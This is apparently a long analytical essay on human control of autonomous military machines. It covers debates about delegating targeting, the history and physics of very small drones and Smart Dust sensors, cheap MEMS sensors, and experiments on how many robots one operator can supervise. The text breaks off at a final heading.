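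Complexity limits prediction more than it limits control. The programmer of a simulated flock can predict that it will hold together, and can stop it, without knowing where a particular bird will be in a minute. Adams had earlier given the stock-market crash of 1987 as an example of things going wrong, and blamed it on computer-driven trading. Exchanges responded with automatic trading halts, which resemble Libicki's stopping points. The halts work because every trader on an exchange is subject to its rules. Two opposing armies have no common authority, and neither can pause the other's machines.

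Data overload depends on the number of sensors and on what commanders ask to see. Adams noted in 2000 that headquarters tend to respond to complexity by demanding more information, which creates more specialists, who demand still more. Part of the overload therefore comes from organisational habit, and a commander could choose to collect less. Filtering can remove much of the rest, with the drawback already described.

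Because countries compete, the argument predicts that war will outgrow human direction rather than only warning that it could. Adams wrote that robots were leading people somewhere they might not wish to end up but "probably are unable to avoid", a line that Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes with approval. *In Defence of Combat Robots* reasons that a person needs time to understand the display and press the button, so a country that insists on this may lose its next war. Requiring human approval is a real disadvantage where seconds decide the outcome. Where a person can approve an attack before the target gets away, removing that person gains very little and adds the risk that an enemy will deceive or hijack the weapon. The competitive pressure to remove people is therefore strongest where the speed premise already holds, or where numbers create the same time pressure.

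### Directing devices and deciding on their use

Even if Adams was right that nobody could direct each device, people might still decide whether, where and when to use the devices. Gunners don't steer a shell after firing it, but the commander who orders a barrage has chosen to attack and picked the area and time. The user of RAND's microrobots would have had much the same choices.

Adams's wording is compatible with this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that future generations may regard tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines". Tactical decisions are about how to fight a particular battle, and a country could hand those decisions over to machines entirely while its leaders still chose whether to go to war.

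*Moths to the Flame*, a book about computing, argues that people who make one such momentous decision are in charge in some sense but have "little real control", because machines then make countless other decisions that depend on it. How far this is true depends on how long the machines keep making decisions. A shell lands within a minute or two, so what the gunner knew when firing is usually still true. Libicki imagined sensors that might lie buried for years before guiding a weapon to a passing tank. By then, the road might be full of refugees.

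The longer a device stays active, the more likely it is to attack the wrong target. Suppose a road carries 200 civilian vehicles a day and a device mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If the device is active for an hour, about eight vehicles pass, and the chance of a wrong attack is below 1 percent. If it is active for 30 days, 6,000 pass, and a wrong attack is almost certain unless something else sets the device off first. The commander's order and the software are the same in both cases. A commander who decides when to activate the device therefore also needs to decide when it should stop, and that decision has no effect unless the device has a timer or can still receive a signal. The think tank CNAS (2015) describes a system as fully autonomous when people cannot intervene once it is acting.

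Quillette defends delegation on different grounds, arguing that whoever writes the rule the machine follows makes the decision, and the machine only carries it out. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has judged the particular attack. The person who wrote the rule hasn't seen the place being attacked, and may have written the rule years earlier for a different war.

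Time pressure can also affect the decision to go to war. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that faster warfare could draw command upwards to political leaders and cut out the staff who would normally advise them. Those leaders might then find a pre-emptive attack attractive. Adams expected almost the reverse in 2000, when he predicted that networks would push decisions down to the squad. Both predictions can come true if soldiers and machines settle the details while a few politicians hurriedly settle the rest. Libicki's worry about a Mesh laid in hours also concerns this time pressure. Humans can still decide whether to go to war under these conditions, but there is no guarantee that they will decide carefully.

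### Herr's reply

In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) argued against the same kind of forecast, though without mentioning Adams. Herr began with an earlier forecast from the 1960s, when American planners thought radar and missiles would make dogfighting obsolete. The armed forces largely stopped teaching it and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. Over Vietnam they then lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force tried to improve its technology, while the Navy founded TOPGUN, a school that gave pilots realistic practice. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force's ratio didn't improve.

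The episode shows that experts have dismissed human skill too early before. It is weaker evidence for the value of training than Herr suggests, because the two services also used different missiles and flew over different parts of North Vietnam. It also doesn't bear on Adams's premise about numbers, because each F-4 had its own crew of two and Adams was asking what happens when machines far outnumber people.

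Herr's other examples are about judgement. During the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a helicopter crashed almost at once, neighbours approached the compound, and the team had to protect itself without shooting unarmed women and children. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more of them, noted that ground radar showed nothing, and correctly reported a false alarm. Both cases support keeping people in decisions where a mistake would be terrible and a single judgement is enough. But Petrov had only one alarm to assess, and he could not have reasoned like that about 200 alarms with 1.5 seconds for each.

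Herr challenged Adams most directly on competition. In a Pentagon-sponsored war game, players defended an island chain by using cyberattacks to cripple the approaching ships' engines and defences. Herr pointed out that if such attacks work, uncrewed systems may be especially vulnerable, because nobody on board can notice that something is wrong, and a hijacked machine may send false signals that all is well. He called this the "cyber-autonomy paradox". Adams's sixth premise leaves out the possibility that an army might lose a war because it had removed people. The paradox gives an army reason to keep people close to its machines, but not to have them approve every shot.

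Advances in computing have since weakened the part of the reply that relied on the limits of computers. Herr wrote in 2015 that image-recognition software could not reliably pick out a stoplight from a moving car. Three years later Quillette described a smartphone app that recognised people and their clothing. Herr also pointed to chess, where people with ordinary programs had beaten specialised supercomputers, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Even where mixed teams remain best, a person need not lead them. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that many future teams will be made up of people directed by an AI.

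Some of Herr's evidence supports Adams's argument. In an Air Force study, service members watched a screen for small icons that represented aircraft flying towards or away from each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5 percent with each further ten minutes, and ended the 40-minute session at 85 percent of its starting level. A weak electric current through the scalp prevented the decline, so Herr suggested enhancing the operators. This is an odd defence of human supervision, because it implies that ordinary operators will struggle. Herr nonetheless expected that one person might soon control "tens or hundreds" of partly autonomous systems, but offered no measurement of how well anyone could do it. Researchers had by then been running experiments on that question for more than a decade.

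## Why the smallest machines stayed weak while their parts spread, 1997 to 2026

Kristofer Pister, one of the outside specialists at RAND's 1992 workshop, tried to build a complete machine of the kind that Libicki and Adams expected to fill the battlefield. In 1997 Pister and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a project called Smart Dust to DARPA. They wanted to fit a sensor, a computer, a power supply and a communication link into one cubic millimetre.

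### Smart Dust

*Smart Dust* (Warneke, Last and colleagues, 2001) described a working device, or "mote", of 63 cubic millimetres. Its chip took up less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, and a hearing-aid battery supplied the power. The mote received a light signal and answered by light, but the chip generated numbers in place of sensor readings.

The team then replaced the battery with solar cells. *An Autonomous 16 mm3 Solar-Powered Node for Distributed Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Warneke, Scott and colleagues, describes a complete mote shrunk to 16 cubic millimetres, which would weigh 37 milligrams if it were solid silicon. It measured the light around it and reported by tilting one mirror of a corner cube, the method RAND had proposed for its sensor net. The reflector worked at 180 metres, so that part of RAND's plan was sound. But the mote needed roughly full sunlight and had to be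 assembled by hand, and manufacturing problems kept its accelerometer out of the finished device.

Larger motes turned out to be more useful. The Berkeley team had built some about an inch across from ordinary components, mainly so that programmers could test networks. In March 2001 a small aircraft dropped several beside a road at the Marine Corps base at Twentynine Palms, California, where they detected passing vehicles and reported them by radio. Two years later Berkeley researchers demonstrated a radio device as small as glitter with a range of at least 40 feet, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Dust gets smarter and smaller* (2003), but it was only one component of a mote. Cook, Lanzisera and Pister later described development at the scale of a cubic centimetre, a thousand times the volume of the original target, and treated the feasibility of a cubic-millimetre node as still an open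 question.

### Micro air vehicles and the Black Hornet

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Microspies*, DARPA's interest in palm-sized aircraft also goes back to the RAND workshop, and the six-inch limit in its 1995 specification was arbitrary. In *Micro Air Vehicles for Optical Surveillance*, a 1996 design study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Davis, Kosicki and colleagues concluded that engineers could build one in two or three years. Their 15-centimetre aircraft would weigh 49 grams, including 36 for propulsion and 5 for the camera and radio together.

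DARPA planned to spend about $35 million through 2000, and Wilson listed projects ranging from a tiny gas turbine to wings driven by artificial muscles. The best-known result was the Black Widow, made by the Californian company AeroVironment. It met the 15-centimetre size limit, flew for 30 minutes on a lithium battery and sent back colour video. But it weighed about 80 grams, over the 57-gram goal, and its radio reached 1.8 kilometres, a fifth of the range DARPA wanted. Newton reported in Flight International that the agency then shelved the programme. American forces did adopt AeroVironment's Wasp III, but its wingspan was 72 centimetres.

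A second programme, Nano Air Vehicle, followed in 2005. Assembly Magazine's *Robotic Insects Get Ready to Deploy* gives its goal as a hovering aircraft of about 10 grams. AeroVironment's own account, *Nano Hummingbird* (2021), describes a flapping-wing machine that a pilot could fly into a building using only live video. According to *The rise of insect surveillance drones* (2014), the Nano Hummingbird had a wingspan of 16.5 centimetres. It weighed 19 grams, nearly twice the goal, hovered for eight minutes and never entered service.

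The Norwegian Black Hornet, a helicopter that fits in a hand, did reach soldiers. It was built by Prox Dynamics, now part of the American company Teledyne FLIR, and by early 2013 British troops in Afghanistan were using it to look over walls and around corners. The first version weighed about 16 grams. The Black Hornet 3 of 2018 weighs 33 grams and flies for 25 minutes up to 2 kilometres away, and the Black Hornet 4 of 2023 weighs 70 grams and flies for over half an hour. The most successful very small aircraft has more than quadrupled in weight because its users wanted better cameras, more range and the ability to fly in wind.

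The Black Hornet also doesn't fit the early forecasts about numbers and price. The British contract covered 160 systems for about £20 million, far from the disposable aircraft at under $1,000 that DARPA had in mind. One soldier normally flies one Black Hornet and watches its video, so it needs no new kind of human supervision.

### Insects, artificial and real

Robert Wood's laboratory at Harvard worked on much smaller flyers, partly with US Air Force money (Callier, 2010, *Tiny MAVs may someday explore and detect environmental hazards*). Its RoboBee weighs 80 milligrams and has a wingspan of 3 centimetres. Strips of piezoelectric ceramic, which bend under a voltage, flap its wings about 120 times a second. *The rise of insect surveillance drones* dates the robot's first controlled hover to the summer of 2012. A wire carried power and commands to the robot, and an outside computer tracked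 it using cameras around the room.

In 2019 the Harvard group flew a four-winged version without a wire. It weighed 259 milligrams, drew its power from solar cells under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight, and stayed up for less than a second.

Research in 2025 improved the robots' agility and durability more than their independence. In January a group at MIT reported that its 750-milligram robot had hovered for 1,000 seconds, and in December the group reported speeds of nearly 2 metres a second. The robot still depended on a wire and an outside computer. A Berkeley group flew a 21-milligram robot without a wire by driving it with a magnetic field from nearby coils, but it can fly only inside that field.

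In June 2025 Chinese state television showed a mosquito-like drone from the National University of Defense Technology. It was reportedly one or two centimetres long and weighed 0.2 to 0.3 grams. The broadcast showed a student holding the drone between two fingers but gave no figures for its endurance, range or payload. This is good evidence that the university can make an insect-sized airframe, but headlines about a spy drone went well beyond that evidence.

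Another approach is to steer real insects, an idea RAND had considered in 1991. DARPA began a programme for this in 2006, and by 2009 researchers at Berkeley could start, stop and turn a large beetle in flight by radio. The insect supplies the wings, muscles and fuel, so the electronics only have to steer it, but they still need power. Chinese researchers reported a 74-milligram controller for bees in 2025, but it ran from a wire. Cockroaches can carry far more and don't have to fly, and they have been used outside the laboratory. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, a Singaporean rescue team sent ten of them into the rubble with electronic backpacks, though they found no survivors.

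The smallest robots cannot leave a dish of liquid. In December 2025, groups at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described one that measures 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt. It has a computer, a temperature sensor and solar cells that supply about 75 billionths of a watt. It swims by creating an electric field that moves the liquid around it.

| Machine | Weight | Power source | Endurance | Range | Use |
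|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Dust mote (about 2002) | Under 40 milligrams | Solar cells | Only in strong light | 180 metres by reflected laser | Laboratory |
| Black Widow (2000) | 80 grams | Battery | 30 minutes | 1.8 kilometres | Test flights |
| Nano Hummingbird (2011) | 19 grams | Battery | 8 minutes' hover | Short, under a nearby pilot | Test flights |
| Black Hornet 3 (2018) | 33 grams | Battery | 25 minutes | 2 kilometres | In military service |
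| Black Hornet 4 (2023) | 70 grams | Battery | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 kilometres | In military service |
| RoboBee (2013) | 80 milligrams | Wire | While connected | Length of the wire | Laboratory |
| Four-winged RoboBee (2019) | 259 milligrams | Solar cells under lamps | Under 1 second | Centimetres | Laboratory |
| MIT flapping robot (2025) | 750 milligrams | Wire | 1,000 seconds | Length of the wire | Laboratory |
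| Berkeley magnetic flyer (2025) | 21 milligrams | Outside magnetic field | While in the field | Centimetres | Laboratory |
| Chinese mosquito-sized drone (2025) | 0.2 to 0.3 grams | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Shown on television |
| Cockroach with backpack (2025) | Roughly 10 grams | The insect, plus a battery for the electronics | Hours | Short, by radio | Earthquake search |
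| Swimming microrobot (2025) | About 7 millionths of a gram | Light | Months, if lit | Within its dish | Laboratory |

### How much power hovering takes

In theory, a craft needs slightly less energy for its weight to hover as it shrinks, so the energy needed for hovering should not be why very small machines fail.

A hovering craft stays up by pushing air downwards. If its rotors or wings sweep an area A and give the air passing through them a downward speed v, the upward force is 2ρAv², where ρ is the density of air. This force must equal the weight W. The least power that can do the job is W × v, which gives:

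P = W^1.5 ÷ √(2ρA)

W is in newtons, so a 1-kilogram craft has a W of 9.8. Shrinking every length of a craft to a quarter cuts its weight by a factor of 64 and its rotor area by a factor of 16. The ideal power falls by a factor of 128, so each kilogram needs half as much power.

Comparing two real machines shows how this advantage is lost. The Crazyflie, a Swedish research quadcopter whose maker publishes its details, weighs 27 grams, close to the weight of a Black Hornet. It has four propellers 4.5 centimetres across. Its battery holds about 3,200 joules and lasts seven minutes, so the machine draws 7.6 watts on average. The 80-milligram RoboBee used about 19 milliwatts. The calculation counts the area swept by its wings as a full circle 3 centimetres across, a slight overestimate because the wings sweep only part of it.

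| | Crazyflie | RoboBee |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 27 grams | 0.08 grams |
| Area swept | 64 square centimetres | 7 square centimetres |
| Ideal hover power | 1.1 watts | 0.53 milliwatts |
| Actual power | 7.6 watts | 19 milliwatts |
| Actual ÷ ideal | 7 | 36 |
| Ideal power per kilogram | 40 watts | 6.6 watts |
| Actual power per kilogram | 280 watts | 240 watts |

In theory, the RoboBee should need a sixth as much power per kilogram as the quadcopter, but in practice it needs almost as much. Its 19-milliwatt figure also doesn't include losses in the equipment its wire connects to. The four-winged version of 2019, which carried its own power circuits, used 110 to 120 milliwatts. That is over 400 watts per kilogram, and more than 40 times the power it should need in theory.

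Small aircraft lose some of their efficiency because of the way air flows around small, slow wings. The Reynolds number, which is proportional to a wing's speed times its size, measures the air's momentum relative to its stickiness. When the number is low, the air clings to the wing and causes more drag. Davis and colleagues expected their 15-centimetre aircraft to get 5 to 8 times as much lift as drag, compared with about 15 times for an airliner and 30 to 50 for a glider. They estimated that its propeller would be 50 to 60 percent efficient, compared with 80 percent or more for a full-sized one.

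These losses multiply. In the Lincoln Laboratory design, the aircraft needed 1.25 watts of useful thrust power to fly level at 13 metres a second. The propeller wasted half the power it received, so the motor had to deliver 2.5 watts, and the motor wasted 40 percent, so the battery had to supply 4.2. Davis and colleagues then doubled that figure so the aircraft could turn, climb and cope with gusts.

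Ordinary electric motors also become very inefficient in insect-sized robots, so Harvard used piezoelectric strips. The strips need around 200 volts, but a solar cell or small battery supplies only a few, so the robot must carry circuits to raise the voltage. In the 2019 robot, the solar cells and these circuits made up more than half the total weight.

Batteries also perform worse as they get smaller. A small one needs a proportionally heavier case, and Davis and colleagues pointed out that makers designed the smallest cells to release energy slowly, for electronics, whereas flight drains a battery within minutes. A 0.3-gram flyer that devoted a third of its weight to a battery as good as the Crazyflie's could hover for 6 to 11 minutes at the two RoboBees' rates of energy consumption, without a camera or radio. No cell that small performs as well, so the real time would be shorter. The sugar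 that fuels a bee holds 20 to 40 times as much energy per gram as a small lithium battery.

Some equipment hardly shrinks with the aircraft. The radio in the Lincoln Laboratory design drew 200 milliwatts, which was only 5 percent of what the 49-gram aircraft used in level flight but ten times what the RoboBee needs to fly. A modern low-power radio chip needs about 10 milliwatts when transmitting. That is still half the RoboBee's flight power, and the chip can't send good video very far.

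Wind affects small craft more because they fly slowly and weigh little for their area. Davis and colleagues wanted their aircraft to fly at 10 to 15 metres a second so that it could make headway against the wind. The MIT robot flies at 2 metres a second, which is remarkably fast for its size, but at that speed it would barely hold its position in a light breeze.

### What a small battery and antenna mean for oversight

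Physics gives some support to Adams's premise about size, because sending information to a supervisor is among the things very small machines do worst. However, the insect-sized robots are unarmed laboratory machines.

The 15-centimetre aircraft in Lincoln Laboratory's 1996 design had a radio that could send 2 million bits a second. An uncompressed picture took 4 million bits, so the operator would receive one every two seconds, and the aircraft would travel 26 metres between pictures. Compression has since greatly increased the picture rate, and the Black Hornet sends live video. The need for a clear path to the antenna is harder to avoid. At a distance of one kilometre, the Lincoln aircraft would have to stay about 100 metres up to keep in contact. Behind a building, it would have to store its pictures and send them later, so a supervisor could only review what it had already done.

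Davis and colleagues noted that an enemy could detect the aircraft by its radio signal, and suggested that it could fly autonomously and stay silent until conditions were better. An army may therefore also choose to give up contact to avoid detection, even when the radio works.

At the scale of Smart Dust, the link is far slower. The reflector on the 16-cubic-millimetre mote could send about 4,000 bits a second. A picture of 4 million bits would take almost 17 minutes, and the laser would have to stay on the mote throughout. Radio was a worse choice for the Berkeley team because it needed several milliwatts of power and an antenna about a centimetre long. A cubic millimetre of battery held about 1 joule, which a 3-milliwatt radio would use up in under six minutes.

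From these figures, the Berkeley team concluded that a mote should do more calculation and send less data, because they expected sending one bit to use about as much energy as 1,000 simple computing operations. This is good engineering for a device that monitors crops or a machine's vibrations. It matters for human control because a weapon would use less energy deciding on the spot than asking a person.

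Receiving orders also used energy. The mote's receiver used 26 microwatts when it was on, so a 1-joule battery could run it for less than 11 hours. Even if the battery powered nothing else, it would last a month only if the receiver was on for less than one second in every minute. *Smart Dust* therefore assumes that motes sleep most of the time with their receivers off. A sleeping mote would not receive an order to stop until it woke up, and a mote that relied on sunlight could receive nothing at night.

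Waiting for approval quickly drains the battery of any machine that hovers. The Crazyflie uses 2.4 percent of its battery during a ten-second wait. If it is last in a queue behind 19 other machines, each needing ten seconds, it uses nearly half. A craft that can land or perch while it waits avoids most of this drain, as does a fixed-wing drone that can glide in circles. The swimming robot from Pennsylvania and Michigan is an extreme case. It reports a temperature by wiggling in a pattern that a person reads through a microscope.

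### How the sensors became cheap

Aircraft and missiles carry accelerometers along with gyroscopes, which measure how fast a craft is turning. In the early 1990s, Barbour, Elwell and Setterlund surveyed these devices in *Inertial Instruments* at Draper Laboratory, which had developed some of the best ones. Most still relied on spinning wheels, laser beams or carefully balanced weights. According to Electronic Design, a complete set of the older mechanical instruments was about the size of a basketball, used hundreds of watts and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

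Barbour and colleagues expected chip-style production to displace most mechanical instruments within 20 years, with no gain in accuracy and often a loss. Most potential buyers, especially civilian ones, didn't need the accuracy.

A MEMS gyroscope uses a tiny vibrating piece of silicon instead of a spinning wheel. When the chip turns, the vibration drifts sideways, and a circuit measures this drift to find the rate of turn. Sparks recounts that carmakers began buying these gyroscopes in bulk in the mid-1990s for systems that stop cars from skidding.

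*Unconventional Systems Integration* (Williams, Dally and colleagues, 1996), a study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined how Analog Devices had made an airbag accelerometer for about $10. The company spent roughly five years and $20 million fitting the design to its existing production line. A development cost of $20 million adds $20,000 to each missile in a run of 1,000, but only 20 cents to each phone in a run of 100 million. This difference is a large part of why the Pentagon's 1995 decision to rely on the car industry worked.

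The chip was good enough for an airbag but not much else. Its moving weight was only a tenth of a milligram, so collisions with air molecules drowned out small signals. In Williams and colleagues' formula, this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the weight, so a weight 100 times lighter is 10 times noisier. They judged the device unsuitable for navigation and its 50-milliwatt power draw too high for battery-powered remote equipment. Packaging was another obstacle. Callahan (2000) reported in *Nanotechnology in a New Era of Strategic Competition* that protecting a MEMS device from its surroundings could account for more than 80 percent of its cost.

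Then prices fell quickly. In the early 2000s Analog Devices released a single-chip gyroscope for about $15. An engineer at another firm told Semiconductor Digest that Honeywell's military versions performed much better but cost far more. Electronic Design reported that car gyroscopes still cost about $10 per axis of rotation when the start-up InvenSense announced a gyroscope for consumer goods with a target price of under $1 per axis.

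Phones provided a huge market for motion sensors. Accelerometers were in 2 percent of phones in 2007 and 28 percent in 2009, according to figures from the research firm iSuppli reproduced in *Unit shipments up but ASPs fall* (2010). The simplest three-axis type cost 90 cents in 2008, and iSuppli expected the price to fall to 34 cents by 2014. In June 2010 the iPhone 4 became the first phone with a gyroscope, and Chakraborty (2010) put the likely price of a three-axis gyroscope at about $2.50. By 2012 manufacturers were shipping 2.75 billion motion sensors a year at an average price below $1, according to Evertiq (2013).

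This was the compelling application that RAND's interviewees had wanted in 1991, though it was unrelated to microrobots. It also put the parts on the open market. Callahan, a US Navy officer, had warned in 2000 that export controls could hardly work on components so small, cheap and common in civilian goods, and that poorer states and insurgents would benefit most.

### Why a cheap drone needs them

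A quadcopter can't stay level without constant adjustments to its motors. If a worn blade or a puff of wind makes the two left propellers of a half-kilogram drone push 1 percent harder than the two on the right, and nothing corrects the difference, the drone could tilt by nearly 30 degrees within a second. By then it would be sliding sideways and still rolling. A pilot watching through a camera can't adjust four motors at once quickly enough to prevent this.

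Hundreds or thousands of times a second, the flight computer compares the rate of turn measured by the gyroscope with the rate the pilot asked for, then speeds up some motors and slows others. Small errors in the gyroscope's readings would add up over minutes and make the computer's estimate of which way is up unreliable. The accelerometer corrects this because, on average, it senses the direction of gravity. Davis and colleagues had already judged in 1996 that microchip gyroscopes were accurate enough to keep a small aircraft stable.

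The price of keeping a drone stable has collapsed, but the price of navigating precisely without outside help has fallen much less. If a drone navigating without satellites misjudges its tilt by half a degree, it mistakes a little of gravity for sideways acceleration, and the error in its calculated position grows to about 150 metres in one minute. VectorNav, which sells navigation sensors, lists consumer models at under $10 and says they cannot navigate usefully without satellites. Models that can navigate without them for less than ten minutes cost $5,000 to $50,000, and those that can do it for hours cost over $100,000.

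A cheap drone gets its position from satellites, from a camera and a map, or from a pilot watching its video. Each method needs an antenna, a camera or a fair amount of computing, and enough battery to run it. A drone the length of a forearm can carry all three for a few hundred dollars, but a RoboBee cannot yet lift any of them.

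## How many machines one person can supervise: experiments from 2003 to 2026

In studies, the number of machines one person could supervise has ranged from one to about a hundred, largely because operators in different experiments did different jobs.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. A robot that nobody attends to usually performs worse as time passes, because it meets an obstacle or finishes its last instruction. Its neglect time is how long it can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it, including the time needed to work out what has gone wrong. These two quantities determine the fan-out:

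fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The operator can attend to 20 other drones before the first one needs help again, so the fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21, which leaves the operator no idle time. By the same formula, one person could supervise the 96 drones in the Chinese demonstration, giving each 30 seconds at a time, only if each drone could fly unattended for 47.5 minutes.

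The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This doesn't help if the robot needs to arrive quickly, but it may be a good choice if the robot needs to examine everything on the way. Making the robot more intelligent doesn't always help either, because if its instructions take much longer to write, the extra interaction time can cancel out the extra neglect time.

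A year later, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out*. Eight people at a time raced for prize money to find ten targets in a simulated maze, each with 18 robots available. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. They tried three kinds of robot, two densities of obstacles and a smaller display that forced people to scroll.

| When the robot meets an obstacle | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
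|---|---|---|---|
| It stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| It bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| It plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Even with the best robots and the easier maze, half of the 18 stood still at any moment. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. This supports part of Thomas Adams's argument, because it means a person can direct fewer machines when the machines are faster.

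Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by setting robots loose and timing them, but the formula then overestimated how many robots one person could control. Videotapes of the sessions showed why. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out. The more the operator misjudged the robot's ability, the further fan-out fell below what that ability would allow. A better drone may therefore not raise fan-out much until its operator has learned what it can do. The robots in Olsen and Wood's simulation never crashed, so they were probably easier to trust than real ones.

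### Waiting for attention

The original formula assumes that a machine gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that machines often have to wait, and they added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the earlier example waits 30 seconds before each interaction, the fan-out falls from 21 to 600 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 11.

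The answer of 11 is correct if drones wait because the operator, with nothing else to do, takes 30 seconds to notice each problem. Those seconds are lost, so each interaction uses a full minute of the operator's time. But if a drone waits because the operator is busy with another one, the operator loses no time. Each drone then needs attention once every 11 minutes, and the operator still spends only 30 seconds on it, which leaves enough time for 22 drones. The formula therefore counts the same half-minute twice when drones queue. A queue can still ruin a mission if the drones cannot wait, but the formula doesn't measure that. Cummings and Mitchell add up all the waits in a mission, so the neglect and interaction times must also cover the whole mission.

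The double counting makes little difference to their own results, because queues caused only about a tenth of the waiting they measured. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The simulation compressed several hours into 30 minutes. On average, drones waited 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed help, 82 seconds while the operator dealt with their problem, and 35 seconds in a queue.

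Cummings and Mitchell gave each group of operators software with a different level of automation. The most basic version listed the schedule as text, and a second drew it as a timeline. A third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, so the operator was on the loop.

Including the waits cut predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The version with the veto had the smallest reduction. Its operators no longer had to arm or fire anything, but they still had to reroute drones after unexpected events, and they sometimes failed to notice when a drone needed rerouting. In the busier sessions, people using the version that recommended changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they stopped noticing drones in trouble, and they could not keep up with even four.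 Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but the unnoticed waits were large enough to be hard to dismiss.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that threshold lowers the practical limit in the example without waiting from 21 drones to 14.

Operators can also have too little to do. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviewed research in which people with very little work became passive and much worse at stepping in when the automation failed. Some studies also found that people knew less about what their robots were doing as the robots became more autonomous. Under the fan-out formula, one person can supervise more machines if each has a longer neglect time, the period it can run without attention. But the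 longer that period is, the less the supervisor may know about the machine when it needs help. Hussein and Abbass favoured systems that shift work between the person and the software during a mission, but said that how to combine the operator's preferences with the software's advice was still an open question.

### One command for all, or one for each

The fan-out formula describes an operator who deals with machines one at a time. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis sorted tasks by command complexity, their term for how the operator's effort grows as machines are added. They borrowed their notation from computer science, where O(n) means the work grows in proportion to n.

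| Operator's effort | Examples | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | Marking an area for the whole group to search; moving in formation | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Proportional to the number, O(n) | Setting each machine's route; identifying victims; approving targets | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Faster than the number, O(>n) | Pushing a box together; timing a joint attack by hand | 7.5 minutes | 14 hours |

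The times are illustrative, based on ten seconds per action and, in the last row, one action for every pair of machines. Box pushing belongs in that row because when one robot pushes its corner too far, the operator has to make a second robot push the other corner, and then the first needs attention again.

Sycara and Lewis expected the hardest tasks to be extremely difficult even with a few robots, so they concentrated on the other two classes. Tasks whose effort is proportional to the number of machines are easy to share, because the machines are independent and a second operator can take half of them. Target approval is in this class. Controlling the group's movement better doesn't reduce the number of targets that somebody has to approve.

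Interfaces that keep the operator's effort constant as a swarm grows are called scale-independent. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) tested such an interface online, where members of the public steered large simulated swarms. Every robot received the same command, so a player could push objects with the whole swarm at once. The researchers chose this kind of control partly because full information about a million robots would overwhelm anyone. People managed the task without special training. They did better when the display showed the state of the swarm very simply, and they moved objects faster by attracting the robots than by repelling them.

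*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gave three reasons for having an operator: a person can notice the software's shortcomings, may know things that the robots don't, and can change the goal. A simple display suits an operator who is only moving the swarm, but it makes the software's mistakes harder to notice because it leaves out most of the detail.

Controlling the whole group at once also limits what the operator can ask for. Sycara and Lewis noted that designers fix much of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard to change during a mission. In one of their experiments, 32 people guided a simulated swarm to gather information that appeared at random places. In open terrain, a simple program written for the task did better than the people. As obstacles and walls were added, people who could select groups of robots did better than the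 program. Human direction was therefore most useful where the designers' rules suited the terrain poorly.

### Software that directs the operator's attention

When machines need individual attention, software can suggest which one to deal with next. Sycara and Lewis tested this with people who supervised simulated rescue robots and looked for victims through the robots' cameras. The robots reported their own breakdowns. When the software showed the quickest repair first, people made fewer false identifications of victims than when it showed requests in order of arrival, and they missed fewer victims than people who saw the whole list and chose for themselves.

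The order of requests on a screen therefore affected how accurately people recognised what the cameras showed. The same rule could cause trouble if an army used it to approve attacks, because the quickest decisions are likely to be the clearest cases. The most doubtful targets would wait longest and might get the least time.

A later approach was to let the software learn what the operator considers important. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot people chose to control when they had only a few to watch, and trained a program to predict these choices. With a larger fleet, the program picked the robot that the operator would probably have chosen if able to watch them all. It helped the twelve people who tried it in a simulated navigation task.

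This assistant can help a person supervise more machines, but it also copies that person's habits. If the person never checks robots that appear to be working well, the program will learn to ignore them too. That is sensible in navigation, where a robot in trouble usually stops or goes the wrong way, but a weapon that has picked the wrong target may appear to be working perfectly.

### One commander and a hundred robots

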